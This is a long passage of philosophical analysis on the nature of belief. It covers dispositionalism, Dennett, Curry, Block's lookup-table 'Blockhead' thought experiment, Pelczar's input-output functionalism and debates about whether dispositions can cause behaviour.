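Moore and Botterill's other objection is that beliefs are not like personality traits. A greedy person tends to do greedy things, though they may hold back when they want to make a good impression. But no belief leads to any particular behaviour by itself, which was also a problem for behaviourists. Socrates, for example, drank from his cup even though he believed it contained hemlock.

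Dispositionalists usually choose examples, such as rain and umbrellas, in which nearly everyone has the same relevant desires. Moore and Botterill ask what the pattern would be for believing that it is 6.30 in the morning. Someone with a train to catch will jump out of bed, someone who wants to rest will go back to sleep, and a soldier on a battlefield will do something else. For the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, the pattern is little more than a tendency to say so when asked, and only if the person wants to be helpful. They compare dispositionalism to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by every possible means of transport.

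They conclude that a belief is information or misinformation, not an attitude, and that what people do with it depends on their attitudes. On this view, a man who "believes he is God's gift to women", one of Schwitzgebel's examples, has an attitude rather than a belief.

Schwitzgebel's account of the dungarees in *Superficialism about Belief* suggests a reply to this objection, though he does not discuss it there. The pattern includes what a person would do given various desires, such as the desire to put off a suitor, as well as thoughts and feelings. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena would be surprised to read that he died in Paris, and would infer that he died on an island. So the pattern includes more than a quiz answer, and Schwitzgebel accepts that nobody could list all of it.

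It is still unclear what makes all these dispositions belong to one belief. People can extend the list because they know the belief's content and can work out what someone with given desires would do if they took it to be true. This suggests that the pattern follows from the content. Lewis's version of functionalism avoids the problem by using a general rule for how beliefs and desires produce actions, instead of a separate pattern for each belief. A superficialist could adopt such a rule and say that a person's dispositions as a whole settle what they believe and want. Moore and Botterill's objection therefore counts more against the idea of a stereotype for each belief than against superficialism in general.

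### How many beliefs does a person have?

Schwitzgebel objects that treating beliefs as stored items raises questions not worth asking. In his 2013 chapter, he considers someone who believes that there are eight planets. This person also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, but it is less clear whether they have further beliefs that there are fewer than 10, 11 and 127. If beliefs are stored items, there should be a fact about how many of them the person has. Schwitzgebel calls attempts to count them a pseudopuzzle. On his view, the person is disposed to act and think as though all these things were true, and there are no separate stored items to count.

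Representationalists reply that the question is real and that psychologists could investigate it. Inferring something usually takes longer than retrieving it. If a person has stored "there are eight planets" but not "there are fewer than 127 planets", they should take slightly longer to agree with the second. The test would have to allow for other causes of delay, since someone may take longer to retrieve an old password than to work out something obvious they have never thought about.

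An experiment of this kind might show which sentences a person has stored, but it would be strange to use it to decide what they believe. If someone took a little longer over 127 than over nine, hardly anyone would conclude that they had only just come to believe there were fewer than 127 planets. A representationalist can say that people believe both what they have stored and what obviously follows from it. But then some beliefs are not stored representations, and whether they count as beliefs depends on how readily the person is disposed to infer them.

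Dennett makes a related point about a case that Saul Kripke invented. Pierre grew up in France and came to think that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty. He now lives in an ugly part of London and thinks that London is not pretty, without realising it is the same city. Philosophers have written hundreds of pages about whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. Dennett says we know exactly what state of mind Pierre is in, because Kripke has told us, but we can't describe it accurately by listing the propositions he believes. Dennett thinks such lists are always simplifications, which work well enough until someone is confused in the way Pierre is.

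### Dennett and Rey

Dennett's reply to Rey in *Get Real* is mostly about consciousness, but it concerns a question that also arises for belief. When everyday words for the mind don't match anything scientists find in the brain, should scientists keep looking for what the words refer to?

Dennett imagines a people who talk about "fatigues". They say that too many fatigues spoil your aim, and their children ask where fatigues go at night. When scientists visit, the people ask them what fatigues really are. Dennett thinks the scientists already know enough about tiredness to see that nothing in the body will turn out to be a fatigue. Similarly, he thinks there may be no fact about exactly which events in a brain are conscious. Rey had proposed that the brain contains sentences in various registers, and that future scientists might find good reasons to identify some registers with consciousness.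 Dennett calls Rey's position "hysterical realism". He answers that the brain divides the relevant work among many structures, so any choice of registers would be arbitrary.

Rey's argument depends on an idea of Putnam's. People used the word "water" long before they knew any chemistry, but it already referred to H2O, because that was the nature of the stuff they were talking about. Perhaps "belief" and "consciousness" also refer to things whose nature scientists have yet to discover. Dennett accepts that this can happen but denies that it always does. Dust, for example, has no hidden nature. Chemically different stuff lying behind bookcases on another planet would also be dust. He thinks many everyday words for the mind are too imprecise to have picked out a natural kind.

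He adds that one natural kind can contain another. All life on Earth is carbon-based, and carbon-based life is a natural kind. But if explorers found Martians with a different chemistry, it would be silly to say that they couldn't be alive because "alive" had always meant carbon-based life. People's earlier use of the word hadn't settled whether it applied to such creatures. This is a good objection to the claim that there must always be a fact about which kind a word refers to, but it doesn't show that "belief" refers to no kind. Whether it does depends on what is actually in people's heads, as Dennett himself says about consciousness.

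Dennett discusses belief more directly in his reply to two other critics, Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne. He asks what physicists would say about an object whose atoms were aligned like a magnet's but which didn't attract iron, or about one that attracted iron without the alignment. He thinks whether to call it a magnet would be a much less urgent question than what was wrong with their physics. People first classified magnets by what they do, and later explained that behavior by their structure. Dennett thinks belief is similar. He agrees that a brain full of sawdust couldn't have beliefs, since a believer needs some internal structure that can change as its beliefs change. But if he met a believer without such structure, he would have to give up his whole theory of the mind, which would be a bigger problem than deciding what to call the creature.

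Dennett also describes Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who laugh at all the same jokes although their brains work differently. If the only difference is in how their neurons use potassium, nobody would say they have different beliefs. Suppose instead that one recognises faces by checking off features and the other by matching the whole face. In some experiments, one would probably recognise faces that the other could not, so they would not have all the same beliefs. But if they did equally well in every possible experiment, Dennett would call the difference physiological, not psychological.

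"Every possible experiment" is a demanding condition, because Dennett counts as surface features even differences that nobody would notice outside a laboratory. Many of the findings that representationalists rely on, such as small differences in reaction time, would be differences in behaviour for him too. He and a representationalist disagree only about systems that would respond identically, and at the same speed, in all circumstances.

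Dennett also doubts that storing sentences is enough for belief. His example is CYC, a computer system that contained millions of hand-written statements and a program for drawing inferences from them. It was about as close to a literal belief box as anyone had built, yet Dennett says that few researchers would accept a theory of what appears in such a box as a theory of belief. A representationalist can reply that CYC did not use its sentences in the right way, since it had no senses and nothing to do. That is probably true, but it implies that belief requires more than stored sentences.

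### What people mean by "belief"

In his 2024 book *Unreal Beliefs*, Krzysztof Posłajko considers what follows if the ordinary concept of belief requires stored internal states and there are none. As Schwitzgebel reports his view, Posłajko thinks the ordinary concept is deep, because people assume that beliefs are hidden states that cause behaviour. If no such states form a natural kind, the concept is misleading and needs revising, but Posłajko doesn't conclude that nobody has beliefs. It can still be true and useful to say that someone believes it is raining, and ordinary people are wrong only about what sort of thing a belief is. He calls this position anti-realism.

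One argument that the ordinary concept is deep appeals to sentences like "she took an umbrella because she believed it was raining". Schwitzgebel replies that "because" doesn't have to introduce a hidden cause. A glass can break because it was fragile, and a curve can get steeper because its equation is exponential. He thinks the everyday concept is mixed. People sometimes talk as though beliefs were separate items stored in the head, but they would also say that the alien finds dungarees hideous. Philosophers can make the concept more precise in either direction, and he thinks they should choose the more useful one.

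Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, suggests that the word "belief" has been used for two different things. An "attitude of belief" is what people ascribe to each other in everyday life. A "cognitive state of belief" is what some scientists think plays a part in how the mind works. In Curry's example, Delia orders a coffee, Mo the barista pours it, and Delia warns her three-year-old son, Roger, that it is very hot. All three believe that there is hot coffee in the mug. But Mo knows what kind of coffee it is and is proud of its temperature, while Roger calls any cup or glass a mug and is now nervous of all of them. They have stored different information and will behave differently, so Curry thinks that no single cognitive state is the belief they share. On Curry's view, they share the belief because each of them fits other people's idea of someone who believes that there is hot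 coffee in the mug.

A representationalist might say that Mo, Delia and Roger all have a representation with the same content, connected differently in each of them. Curry acknowledges that some philosophers would say this about content, but replies that the representations would still play different roles, and that psychofunctionalists define beliefs by their roles. This is a problem for anyone who defines the role in great detail, but a representationalist who defined it more loosely could still say that all three are in the same state.

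Curry goes further and says that what someone believes can depend on who is describing them. He compares belief to colour. In a photograph of a striped dress, about 60% of people see white and gold and about 30% see blue and black, and he thinks the picture really does have different colours for different viewers. He gives the example of Ella, who is severely depressed and says that she wants to die. Brown concludes that she believes she ought to kill herself. Jones has a theory that nobody can really believe this, so he thinks she is confused about her own beliefs. Both men know all of Ella's dispositions, and they are equally good at predicting what people like her will do. Curry says that Ella has one belief for Brown and another for Jones.

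This is hard to accept, because Jones's theory is about what human beings are able to believe, and it seems like a theory that could be wrong. Curry replies that beliefs depend on how people actually interpret each other, however imperfectly, just as colours depend on human eyes that miss much of the spectrum. He also notes that one can distinguish attitudes from cognitive states without accepting this conclusion. A philosopher could instead say that there is no fact about which belief Ella has, which is closer to Dennett's view.

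Curry's theory also implies that there would be no attitudes of belief if no creatures could ascribe them. Before any animal could think about another's mind, an owl hunting a mouse would have had whatever cognitive states guided the hunt, but no belief about where the mouse was. Schwitzgebel's theory does not imply this, because the owl had its dispositions whether or not anyone could recognise the pattern.

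Representationalists think that whether people have beliefs depends on what scientists find in the brain, whereas Schwitzgebel thinks people need only have the right patterns of dispositions, which they obviously do. His realism is therefore harder to refute, but it also claims less. He compares belief to fish, an everyday category that does not match any single branch of the evolutionary tree. He thinks such categories are real enough, and that this is most of his disagreement with Posłajko, apart from the importance he gives to conscious experience. They agree that people say true things about one another's beliefs, and that these statements can be true without any stored sentences in the head. Posłajko calls that anti-realism because he thinks ordinary people expect beliefs to be something more.

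## Could a giant lookup table have beliefs?

Schwitzgebel's alien can find plaid dungarees hideous as long as it behaves, feels and reasons in the right ways, whatever its head contains. To test how much internal workings matter, Block imagined a machine that responds like an intelligent person, but only by looking up stored responses. Philosophers call such a being a Blockhead.

### A machine that looks up its replies

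Block was criticizing Alan Turing's suggestion that a machine is intelligent if it passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One problem is that judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

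In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block therefore improves the idea before attacking it. He drops the judge and considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, so something without it has no beliefs. This view avoids the usual objections to behaviourism. A paralysed person still has the capacity, even if they can't use it. And although someone might convincingly pretend to be in pain, it is hard to see how anyone could perfectly fake intelligence without having it.

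Block's machine is a counterexample to the improved view. A typist can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list them all, keep those in which the second speaker always makes sense, and store these on tape. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types the fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up.

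In another version, the programmers write one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point, so the possible conversations form a branching tree. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what a particular person would say. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block chooses Aunt Bubbles, whose nephew has brought her in to answer questions. If the judge asks for an explanation of general relativity, the stored reply is that the judge should ask her nephew, the professor. If the judge then types gibberish, the stored reply is that her nephew warned her about weird messages.

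This machine only types, but Block thinks the same method would work for a robot with the full range of human behaviour, provided that the number of possible inputs in a finite time is finite. Suppose Martians had eyes that sent their brains a series of pictures made of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. Nobody would deny that the Martians were intelligent just because of their eyes, yet the number of possible series they could see in a lifetime would be finite. Programmers could in principle list every series and store a movement for each.

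### A brain made of spreadsheets

Pelczar describes a Blockhead with a human body. Surgeons remove a person's brain, keep it alive in a vat and connect it to the body by radio, with a pair of devices for each severed nerve fibre. They then disconnect the brain and connect the radio links to a computer running an enormous Excel workbook.

Each sheet in the workbook has three columns, which list codes for the possible states of the body's senses, codes for the muscle responses, and the numbers of the sheets to open next. At each moment the computer finds the row for the current sensory state, sends that row's signal to the muscles, and opens the sheet whose number is in that row. The entries give the body exactly the behavioural dispositions it would have with its original brain. The radio receivers are this artificial brain's input surface, the transmitters are its output surface, and the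 workbook is its internal wiring.

A single sheet would not be enough, because it would always give the same output for the same input, and the body could never learn anything. Block's drinks machine, which charges ten cents for a Coke, is a simple example. It is equivalent to a workbook with two sheets:

| Open sheet | Input | Output | Next sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nickel | nothing | 2 |
| 1 | dime | Coke | 1 |
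| 2 | nickel | Coke | 1 |
| 2 | dime | Coke and a nickel | 1 |

A Coke machine with only one sheet would have to give a Coke for every nickel or for none. With two sheets, its response to a nickel can depend on whether it already has one. Similarly, a Blockhead needs one sheet for meeting someone who has told it their name and another for meeting the same person if they haven't.

A person's responses can depend on anything that has happened to them, so the simplest method is to have a separate sheet for every possible history. If there are k possible inputs at each step, the workbook needs one sheet to begin with, k sheets for the second step, k² for the third, and so on. To get through T steps and still have a sheet ready for the next input, it needs this many sheets:

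> 1 + k + k² + … + k^T = (k^(T+1) − 1)/(k − 1)

With ten possible inputs and 20 steps, this comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁰ sheets. At ten steps a second, that covers two seconds of life for a body whose senses can be in only ten states. If the senses consisted of 100 cells, each either on or off, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible inputs at the first step alone.

Some histories could share a sheet, as they do in the drinks machine, which never needs more than two sheets, however long it runs. But people remember a great deal, so few of their possible histories would leave them with exactly the same dispositions. Pelczar says that building a Blockhead's brain would take more resources than the physical universe contains. The typing machine is also impractical. Block calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them,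 there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings.

### Block's conclusion

Block says his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it types a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that remark, and the machine only looked it up. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is good at chess.

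Block argues that the lookup machine is unintelligent because its processing is so simple. He says it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers. He also answers the objection that programmers are responsible for whatever a machine does. If they instead gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he replies, its intelligence would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents helped to produce it.

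Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He doesn't require the processing to be like a human's. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved as humans do but their minds worked quite differently. He claims only that some kinds of processing are too simple to count as intelligent. He can't say exactly what "richness" the machine lacks, but he thinks he doesn't need to, just as people could reject a definition of life that applied to paper clips without having a better one.

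If Block is right about Blockheads, behaviourism about belief is false. So is I/O functionalism, because a Blockhead's artificial brain has the same I/O properties as a human brain. It is less clear whether his argument affects Schwitzgebel's theory, which requires believers to have certain experiences as well as certain behaviour. Schwitzgebel could say that a Blockhead has no experiences and is therefore a borderline believer at best. But the main reason to think it has no experiences is the way its brain works internally, since it would complain of toothache as convincingly as anyone.

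David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson (2007), in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, agree with Block about Blockheads but are still functionalists. They think the ordinary idea of belief already includes requirements about what happens inside a believer, and that a Blockhead doesn't meet them. Pelczar thinks a Blockhead has all the beliefs of the person whose brain it replaced, so he has to show that none of the proposed requirements is necessary.

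### Responses that already exist

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson require a person's later thoughts to come from earlier ones in the right way. If a brain scientist put a probe into someone's brain and caused the thought that person needed to prove Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, this would not show that the person was clever.

In a Blockhead, the sheet that will control Tuesday's responses already exists on Monday. Monday's events affect which sheet the computer opens on Tuesday, but not what is on it. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by referring the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The first recipe doesn't affect what is in the second. But in a person, Monday's thoughts and experiences help produce the state that controls Tuesday's responses.

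Pelczar replies that a Blockhead's later dispositions do depend on its earlier states. Its dispositions depend on which sheet of the workbook is open, and that depends on which sheets were open before and what its senses detected. He thinks the only important difference from a human brain is that the workbook contains all the possible dispositions in advance.

To show that this doesn't matter, Pelczar imagines that before he was born, a demon wrote down every set of dispositions that his brain could ever have. The demon's notebook would obviously not prevent Pelczar from having a mind. Pelczar then supposes that the demon uses the notebook. Pelczar's brain states can't produce one another, so at every moment the demon looks up the brain's past states and present input and puts the brain into the state listed there. Many early modern philosophers thought that God caused all changes in the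 world in roughly this way, and their theory, even if it was wrong, didn't imply that they had no beliefs.

The unused notebook shows that having a person's possible responses written down is harmless, but the second story is less convincing. The demon is much like the scientist with the probe, except that the demon intervenes at every moment. If thoughts produced by the probe don't show that a person is intelligent, it is not obvious why thoughts produced by the demon should.

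The demon produces exactly what a normal brain would have produced, which may make it seem obvious that the brain in Pelczar's story has beliefs. The theory about God is a poor guide here, because in Nicolas Malebranche's version God acts by general laws, so there is a general reason why one thought follows another. A demon who only looks up pages need not follow any such laws. The brain in the story also still has all its neurons, in the states they would normally be in. A mainstream functionalist could say that it has beliefs because of this internal organisation, which a Blockhead lacks.

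### Can a Blockhead reason?

Another proposed requirement is that a thinker's thoughts be systematically related, as they are when someone infers a conclusion from premises. Pelczar associates this proposal with Fodor, Zenon Pylyshyn and Martin Davies. In his example, someone believes that the rooster is crowing and that if the rooster is crowing, the sun is about to rise. They infer that the sun is about to rise. Pelczar says the third belief depends on the other two, which makes this an inference rather than three thoughts in a row.

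Mainstream functionalists will say that each of the three beliefs involves a state deep in the brain, and that the third state depends on the first two. Pelczar thinks I/O functionalists can say the same about I/O states. A Blockhead has the same I/O states as the person it replaced, and Pelczar says these states depend on one another in the same way, so if the person reasons, the Blockhead does too.

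He admits that not every kind of dependence is enough. If the first two beliefs gave someone a stroke, and the damage happened to produce the third belief, this would not be an inference. To exclude such cases, he suggests we might require either that the person has the third belief in all nearby possible situations in which they have the first two, or that the first two make the third very probable. Neither condition is about the brain's internal wiring.

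But both conditions are too weak. Imagine a hypnotist who gives people beliefs in sets of three and would never give them the first two without the third. His subjects would meet both conditions without inferring anything, because the third belief would come from the hypnotist and not from the other two.

A Blockhead seems to be in a similar position. When the rooster crows, the computer opens a sheet with suitable responses to questions about both roosters and sunrises. Those responses are on the same sheet because whoever compiled the workbook put them there. Similarly, the detective in a novel draws the right conclusion from the clues only because the author made the last chapter fit the earlier ones.

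Pelczar also suggests that I/O functionalists could identify a belief with a state of the whole brain, including its wiring, while still holding that the state's I/O properties make it a belief. They could then explain inference as mainstream functionalists do. This might allow a Blockhead to have beliefs, but it raises a problem that Pelczar leaves unsolved. If inference requires one internal state to produce another, a Blockhead might never infer anything, even though the person it replaced did. I/O functionalists can't accept this, because inferring is a mental property too. They would have to say that inference consists only in having beliefs that reliably go together, but then the hypnotist's subjects would be making inferences.

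### The cost of looking things up

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought that the job of intelligence is to prevent explosive searches, in which each extra step of a problem multiplies the work. Dennett raised a similar objection to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978, saying that an intelligent system had to respond sensibly without such a search.

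Pelczar explains this kind of explosion by comparing two procedures. Given a string of n digits, one takes 2ⁿ steps to produce an answer and the other takes n². Suppose each step takes a picosecond (a trillionth of a second). For 100 digits, the first procedure takes about 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. The second takes 10,000 steps, or 10 nanoseconds. Pelczar gives figures of 30 billion years and a tenth of a nanosecond, which are both too low, but the errors don't affect his point.

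The objection fits Block's first machine better than Pelczar's workbook. Block's machine searches its whole list of conversations before each reply, while Pelczar's computer searches only one sheet, because the third column lists which sheet to open next. The number of sheets grows exponentially, so the problem is mainly storage.

Pelczar replies that an inefficient way of thinking is still a way of thinking. Mammals use more energy than lizards to keep their bodies at a workable temperature, but both regulate their temperature. He also imagines a world with different natural laws, where a human brain takes far more energy to run than a Blockhead's, but there is energy to spare. The people there would still think. There is also no obvious minimum level of efficiency for thinking. Beings with more efficient brains than humans have would be wrong to conclude that humans had no intelligence.

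Block also rejects the efficiency requirement, although he thinks his machine is unintelligent. He argues that requiring an intelligent system to avoid exponential explosion altogether might exclude humans, whose brains may only postpone it, while requiring it only to postpone the explosion for long enough might let in some version of his machine. He adds that anyone who requires a particular kind of processing concedes his main point, that behaviour alone doesn't determine whether something is intelligent.

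Block then describes a machine that might avoid the explosion but still seems unintelligent to him. It calculates the movements of all the particles in a person's body and makes a robot move the same way. He thinks that when the person is doing philosophy, the machine is only calculating where particles will go, though he admits that he hasn't fully argued for this. The machine is also a harder case than the lookup table, because its calculation might reproduce much of the organisation of the person's brain.

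Efficiency can be evidence of how a system works, though Pelczar is right that thinking doesn't have to be efficient. If a system of ordinary size responds sensibly in more situations than it could store responses for, it must be using some general method. Perhaps a mind needs general methods, even if they are inefficient.

### Tables and rules

According to Pelczar, Jens Kipper proposes that a system is intelligent to the extent that it relies on data compression. A Blockhead's brain uses none. Pelczar describes compression as a way of sending information with fewer resources, for example by using short signals for common messages and long ones for rare messages. If compression is valuable only because it saves resources, then Pelczar's reply about efficiency applies to it too.

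But besides saving resources, compression can replace many separate answers with a few principles that produce them all. A table showing the product of every pair of numbers up to 20 digits long would need about 10⁴⁰ rows. Instructions for long multiplication give the same answers and fit on a page, because every product can be worked out from the same few principles. In the table, each answer is a separate entry, so a misprint in one would not affect the others.

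Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say that someone who can find square roots only by looking them up doesn't fully understand what a square root is. If compression matters because it involves this sort of understanding, Pelczar's point about resources doesn't answer Kipper.

An I/O functionalist could reply that people show they understand a principle by applying it correctly to new cases, and a complete table gives the right answer in every case. They could also ask how much compression a mind needs. Suppose engineers gradually shrank a Blockhead's workbook, first combining sheets that gave the same responses, then replacing groups of entries with rules for generating them, until they had a program organised like a human brain. The body's behavioural dispositions would stay the same throughout, so it might seem strange if beliefs appeared somewhere along the way.

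Mainstream functionalists can say that the system would gradually come to have beliefs as its organisation changed. This is a reasonable answer, since many categories have vague boundaries. But then, even if Block is right about the original workbook, his example doesn't show how much the engineers would have to change the system for it to have beliefs.

### Intelligence exercised in advance

Dennett has another answer to Block in *Get Real*. He points out that intelligent people often solve problems before they arise. A navigator, for example, goes to sea with a book of tables containing the answers to difficult calculations, and looking up the ship's position in it shows foresight, not mindlessness.

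Dennett also imagines that Oscar Wilde lay awake at night inventing replies to things people might say to him, and memorised several dozen at a time. This might disappoint Wilde's admirers, but the jokes would still be his. Similarly, Dennett says, if a contestant in a Turing test used a giant lookup table, there could still be an intelligent agent at work, one who had thought of the replies earlier. He adds that people who inspected the machine might not be able to tell who the agent was.

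Block would say that the agents were the programmers. He and Dennett agree that someone clever had to write the replies, unless the table arose by accident. Dennett accepts that such an accident is logically possible but doesn't think it matters.

It is harder to say whose beliefs a Blockhead would be expressing. Suppose it looks out of the window and says it is raining. Its programmers might have died years ago, and they had no belief about that day's weather. At most they believed that a certain person would say it was raining if that person saw rain. If they were imitating an aunt who thinks the Earth is flat, they didn't have to share that belief either.

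The people who compiled a navigator's tables didn't know where the ship would be, so the belief about its position is the navigator's. A Blockhead's programmers likewise don't know what it will be asked, but a Blockhead has no navigator to read its tables. Block compares it to a two-way radio, but when someone asks a question by radio, a person at the other end hears it and answers, and the answer expresses that person's beliefs. The Blockhead's programmers never hear the question. The intelligence they stored in advance may explain where its jokes come from, but that doesn't make its beliefs theirs. So when it says that it is raining, either the Blockhead believes this or the remark expresses nobody's belief.

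### What an impossible machine can prove

Dennett doesn't think philosophers should worry much about Blockheads. He compares them to an exact copy of a shark born to a cow. If someone asked a biologist whether the copy was really a shark, the biologist would probably assume the question was a joke. Dennett says only an intelligent, thinking agent will ever pass the Turing test in the actual world. He sees no reason why a theory of the mind should also cover things that are merely logically possible.

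Block thinks logical possibility is enough because he is testing a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies, an unintelligent machine with that capacity is as impossible as a married bachelor. A coherent description of such a machine would refute the claim even if nobody could build it. He adds that the machine might be physically possible somewhere if matter were infinitely divisible, since any amount of tape could then fit in a space the size of a human head.

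This argument still relies on the judgement that the machine doesn't think. People may not be good at judging a system so unlike anything they have encountered, and a workbook too big for the universe is hard to picture. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reply that the judgement is a natural extension of more familiar ones, such as the judgement that someone who has to ask an expert about every move doesn't understand chess.

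Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson are more suspicious of people's judgements about another of Block's examples, in which the people of China control a robot by phoning each other, each doing the job of one neuron. Many people feel sure that this system has no mind. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson suggest that this is because the system is too large for people to see as a single thing. But a Blockhead's workbook would be far larger, so the same suspicion might apply to judgements about it. They can treat the two cases differently because the phone network has the same organisation as a human brain and the workbook doesn't. But then they are relying partly on their theory of what a mind requires, not only on how the cases seem.

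An I/O functionalist might claim only that, under the laws of nature, anything with human I/O properties has a mind. If those laws rule out Blockheads, this functionalist can agree with Block that a Blockhead would have no mind. Blockheads would then also not support mainstream functionalism as Pelczar defines it, because its defenders need an example that the laws of nature allow.

Block suggests that a more modest machine, with a relatively small set of stored replies and some of Weizenbaum's tricks, could do about as well as most people in a Turing test. But it wouldn't have all the input-output properties of a human brain. To have them, a machine that could actually exist would need to produce most of its responses without storing them in advance, as language models already do.

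Pelczar can't avoid the problem by appealing to the laws of nature, because he says that having a belief *is* having certain input-output properties. If they are the same property, nothing could have one without the other, even in a world with different laws. His view therefore implies that a Blockhead would believe everything the person it replaced believed. He accepts this, but most people would find it very hard to believe without a strong independent argument that the properties are identical.

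## What is the case for identifying beliefs with input-output features?

Pelczar has two arguments that beliefs are input-output (I/O) properties of brains, one about what causes people's behaviour and the other about what brains evolved to do. The paper is forthcoming in *Synthese*, and nobody seems to have published a reply yet. But philosophers have argued about causation and biological function for decades, and much of what they have said applies to his arguments.

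### The causal argument

Pelczar thinks people attribute beliefs to explain each other's behaviour, and do so so instinctively that they forget they are explaining anything. He calls behaviour "mindlike" if people would normally take it as evidence that someone has certain mental features. For example, saying that voles are mammals is normally evidence of believing it. A mindlike disposition is a bodily disposition that people would normally treat as such evidence.

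Dispositions are better evidence of belief than behaviour is. Pelczar imagines an atheist who plays a religious person on stage, or pretends to be religious to escape persecution. He may say and do everything a religious person would, but unlike a religious person, he is disposed to deny that God exists once he is off stage or among more tolerant people. So behaviour is evidence of belief mainly because it shows how people are disposed to behave. Pelczar adds that even dispositions are only evidence, and can mislead.

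His causal argument has two premises:

- **C1.** People's cognitive features, such as beliefs and desires, are the ones primarily responsible for their mindlike behaviour and dispositions.
- **C2.** The features primarily responsible for these are I/O features of people's brains.
- **C3.** So people's cognitive features are I/O features of their brains.

Features are "primarily responsible" if they are typically the immediate causes of the behaviour and directly sustain the dispositions.

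Pelczar defends C1 as common sense. People think believing it's raining makes someone take an umbrella, not that taking the umbrella causes the belief or that the two merely coincide. Lewis and Armstrong thought such claims were true by definition, but Pelczar only needs them to be true, and he allows for exceptions. He considers C2 uncontroversial, except for certain reflexes.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Lewis argued in much the same way that a belief is whatever neural state plays its role, but that state could be deep inside the brain. Pelczar's argument identifies beliefs with surface features only because he requires the cause to be immediate, so it depends on what "immediate" means.

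### How immediate is an immediate cause?

Beliefs can't be patterns of firing in motor neurons, because someone might open a door with exactly the same movements whether they believed that a guest had arrived or that the house was on fire. But motor neurons are the last thing in the brain to fire before a movement. So if beliefs are the immediate causes of behavior, "immediate" can't simply mean "last".

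Pelczar avoids this problem by counting dispositions among a brain's I/O properties. He prefers to define a disposition by how probable an output is, given an input. The person expecting a guest and the person fleeing a fire have different dispositions because they would respond differently to the smell of smoke.

But then the belief is no longer the last step before the movement, which is consistent with common sense. Someone who believes it is raining usually decides to take an umbrella and then takes it, and many beliefs affect behaviour only by leading to other beliefs. C1 is therefore plausible only if an "immediate" cause can be a few steps away from its effect, and in that case a state deep in the wiring might count as an immediate cause too.

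In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo uses an argument from Bertrand Russell to show what goes wrong if we insist on the nearest cause. A cause can produce a later effect only through something that happens in between. The cause is then not enough, because the effect would not have followed without the intermediate event, and not needed, because the effect would have followed from the intermediate event anyway. By this reasoning, nothing ever causes anything later than itself. Yablo concludes that the argument's standard for causes is too strict.

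Pelczar can reply that "direct" refers to dependence, not the order of events. The wiring gives the body its dispositions only by giving the brain its I/O features, so the I/O features sustain those dispositions more directly than the wiring does. This is a better reason for C2, but it explains only how a person comes to have certain dispositions. C2 also says that I/O features cause behaviour, and it is not obvious that they can do so if they are themselves dispositions.

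### Can a disposition cause anything?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. This makes it hard to say what a glass's fragility contributes when the glass breaks.

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argue in *Three Theses about Dispositions* that a glass's fragility contributes nothing to its breaking when struck. They hold that every disposition has a causal basis, that the disposition is distinct from this basis, and that dispositions are not causally active. The basis of the glass's fragility is the way its molecules are bonded. Fragility is distinct from that bonding because other fragile objects have different structures. The blow and the bonding are together enough to break the glass, so fragility is not a further cause.

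The two robot controllers raise the same problem. Controllers A and B are both disposed to switch on the output unit when exactly one input unit is on, but they do so through different hidden units. Once an engineer traces the signal through those units, the disposition doesn't seem to be an additional cause. Pelczar acknowledges that a human brain's input-output dispositions also depend largely on its wiring. If dispositions are never causes, the wiring causes people's behaviour, and C2 is false.

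Armstrong thought that a disposition is identical to its causal basis. If he was right, the input-output dispositions of human brains are states of their wiring, and C2 could be true. But then C3 would imply that human beliefs are states of the wiring, which many of Pelczar's opponents already think.

In *Are Dispositions Causally Relevant?*, McKitrick (2005) argues instead that dispositions are causally relevant on the most plausible accounts of causal relevance. Philosophers have proposed various tests for this, such as whether the effect depends on the property or whether the property helps to explain it. If she is right, I/O dispositions can help to cause behaviour even if they are distinct from the wiring. But the wiring is surely relevant too, so Pelczar would still need a reason to say that the I/O features are primarily responsible.

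### Causes that fit their effects

Yablo has a principle that might supply this reason. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet patch. It seems better to say that it pecked because the patch was red than because it was scarlet, since it would have pecked at any other shade of red. Yablo says that one possible cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have occurred had the first occurred without the second, so redness screens off scarletness here.

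According to Yablo's proportionality principle, no part of a cause may screen it off, and the cause must screen off anything it is part of. Yablo uses "part" in an unusual sense, in which being red is part of being scarlet, and drinking hemlock is part of guzzling it. A cause that meets these conditions is enough for the effect but includes no unnecessary detail.

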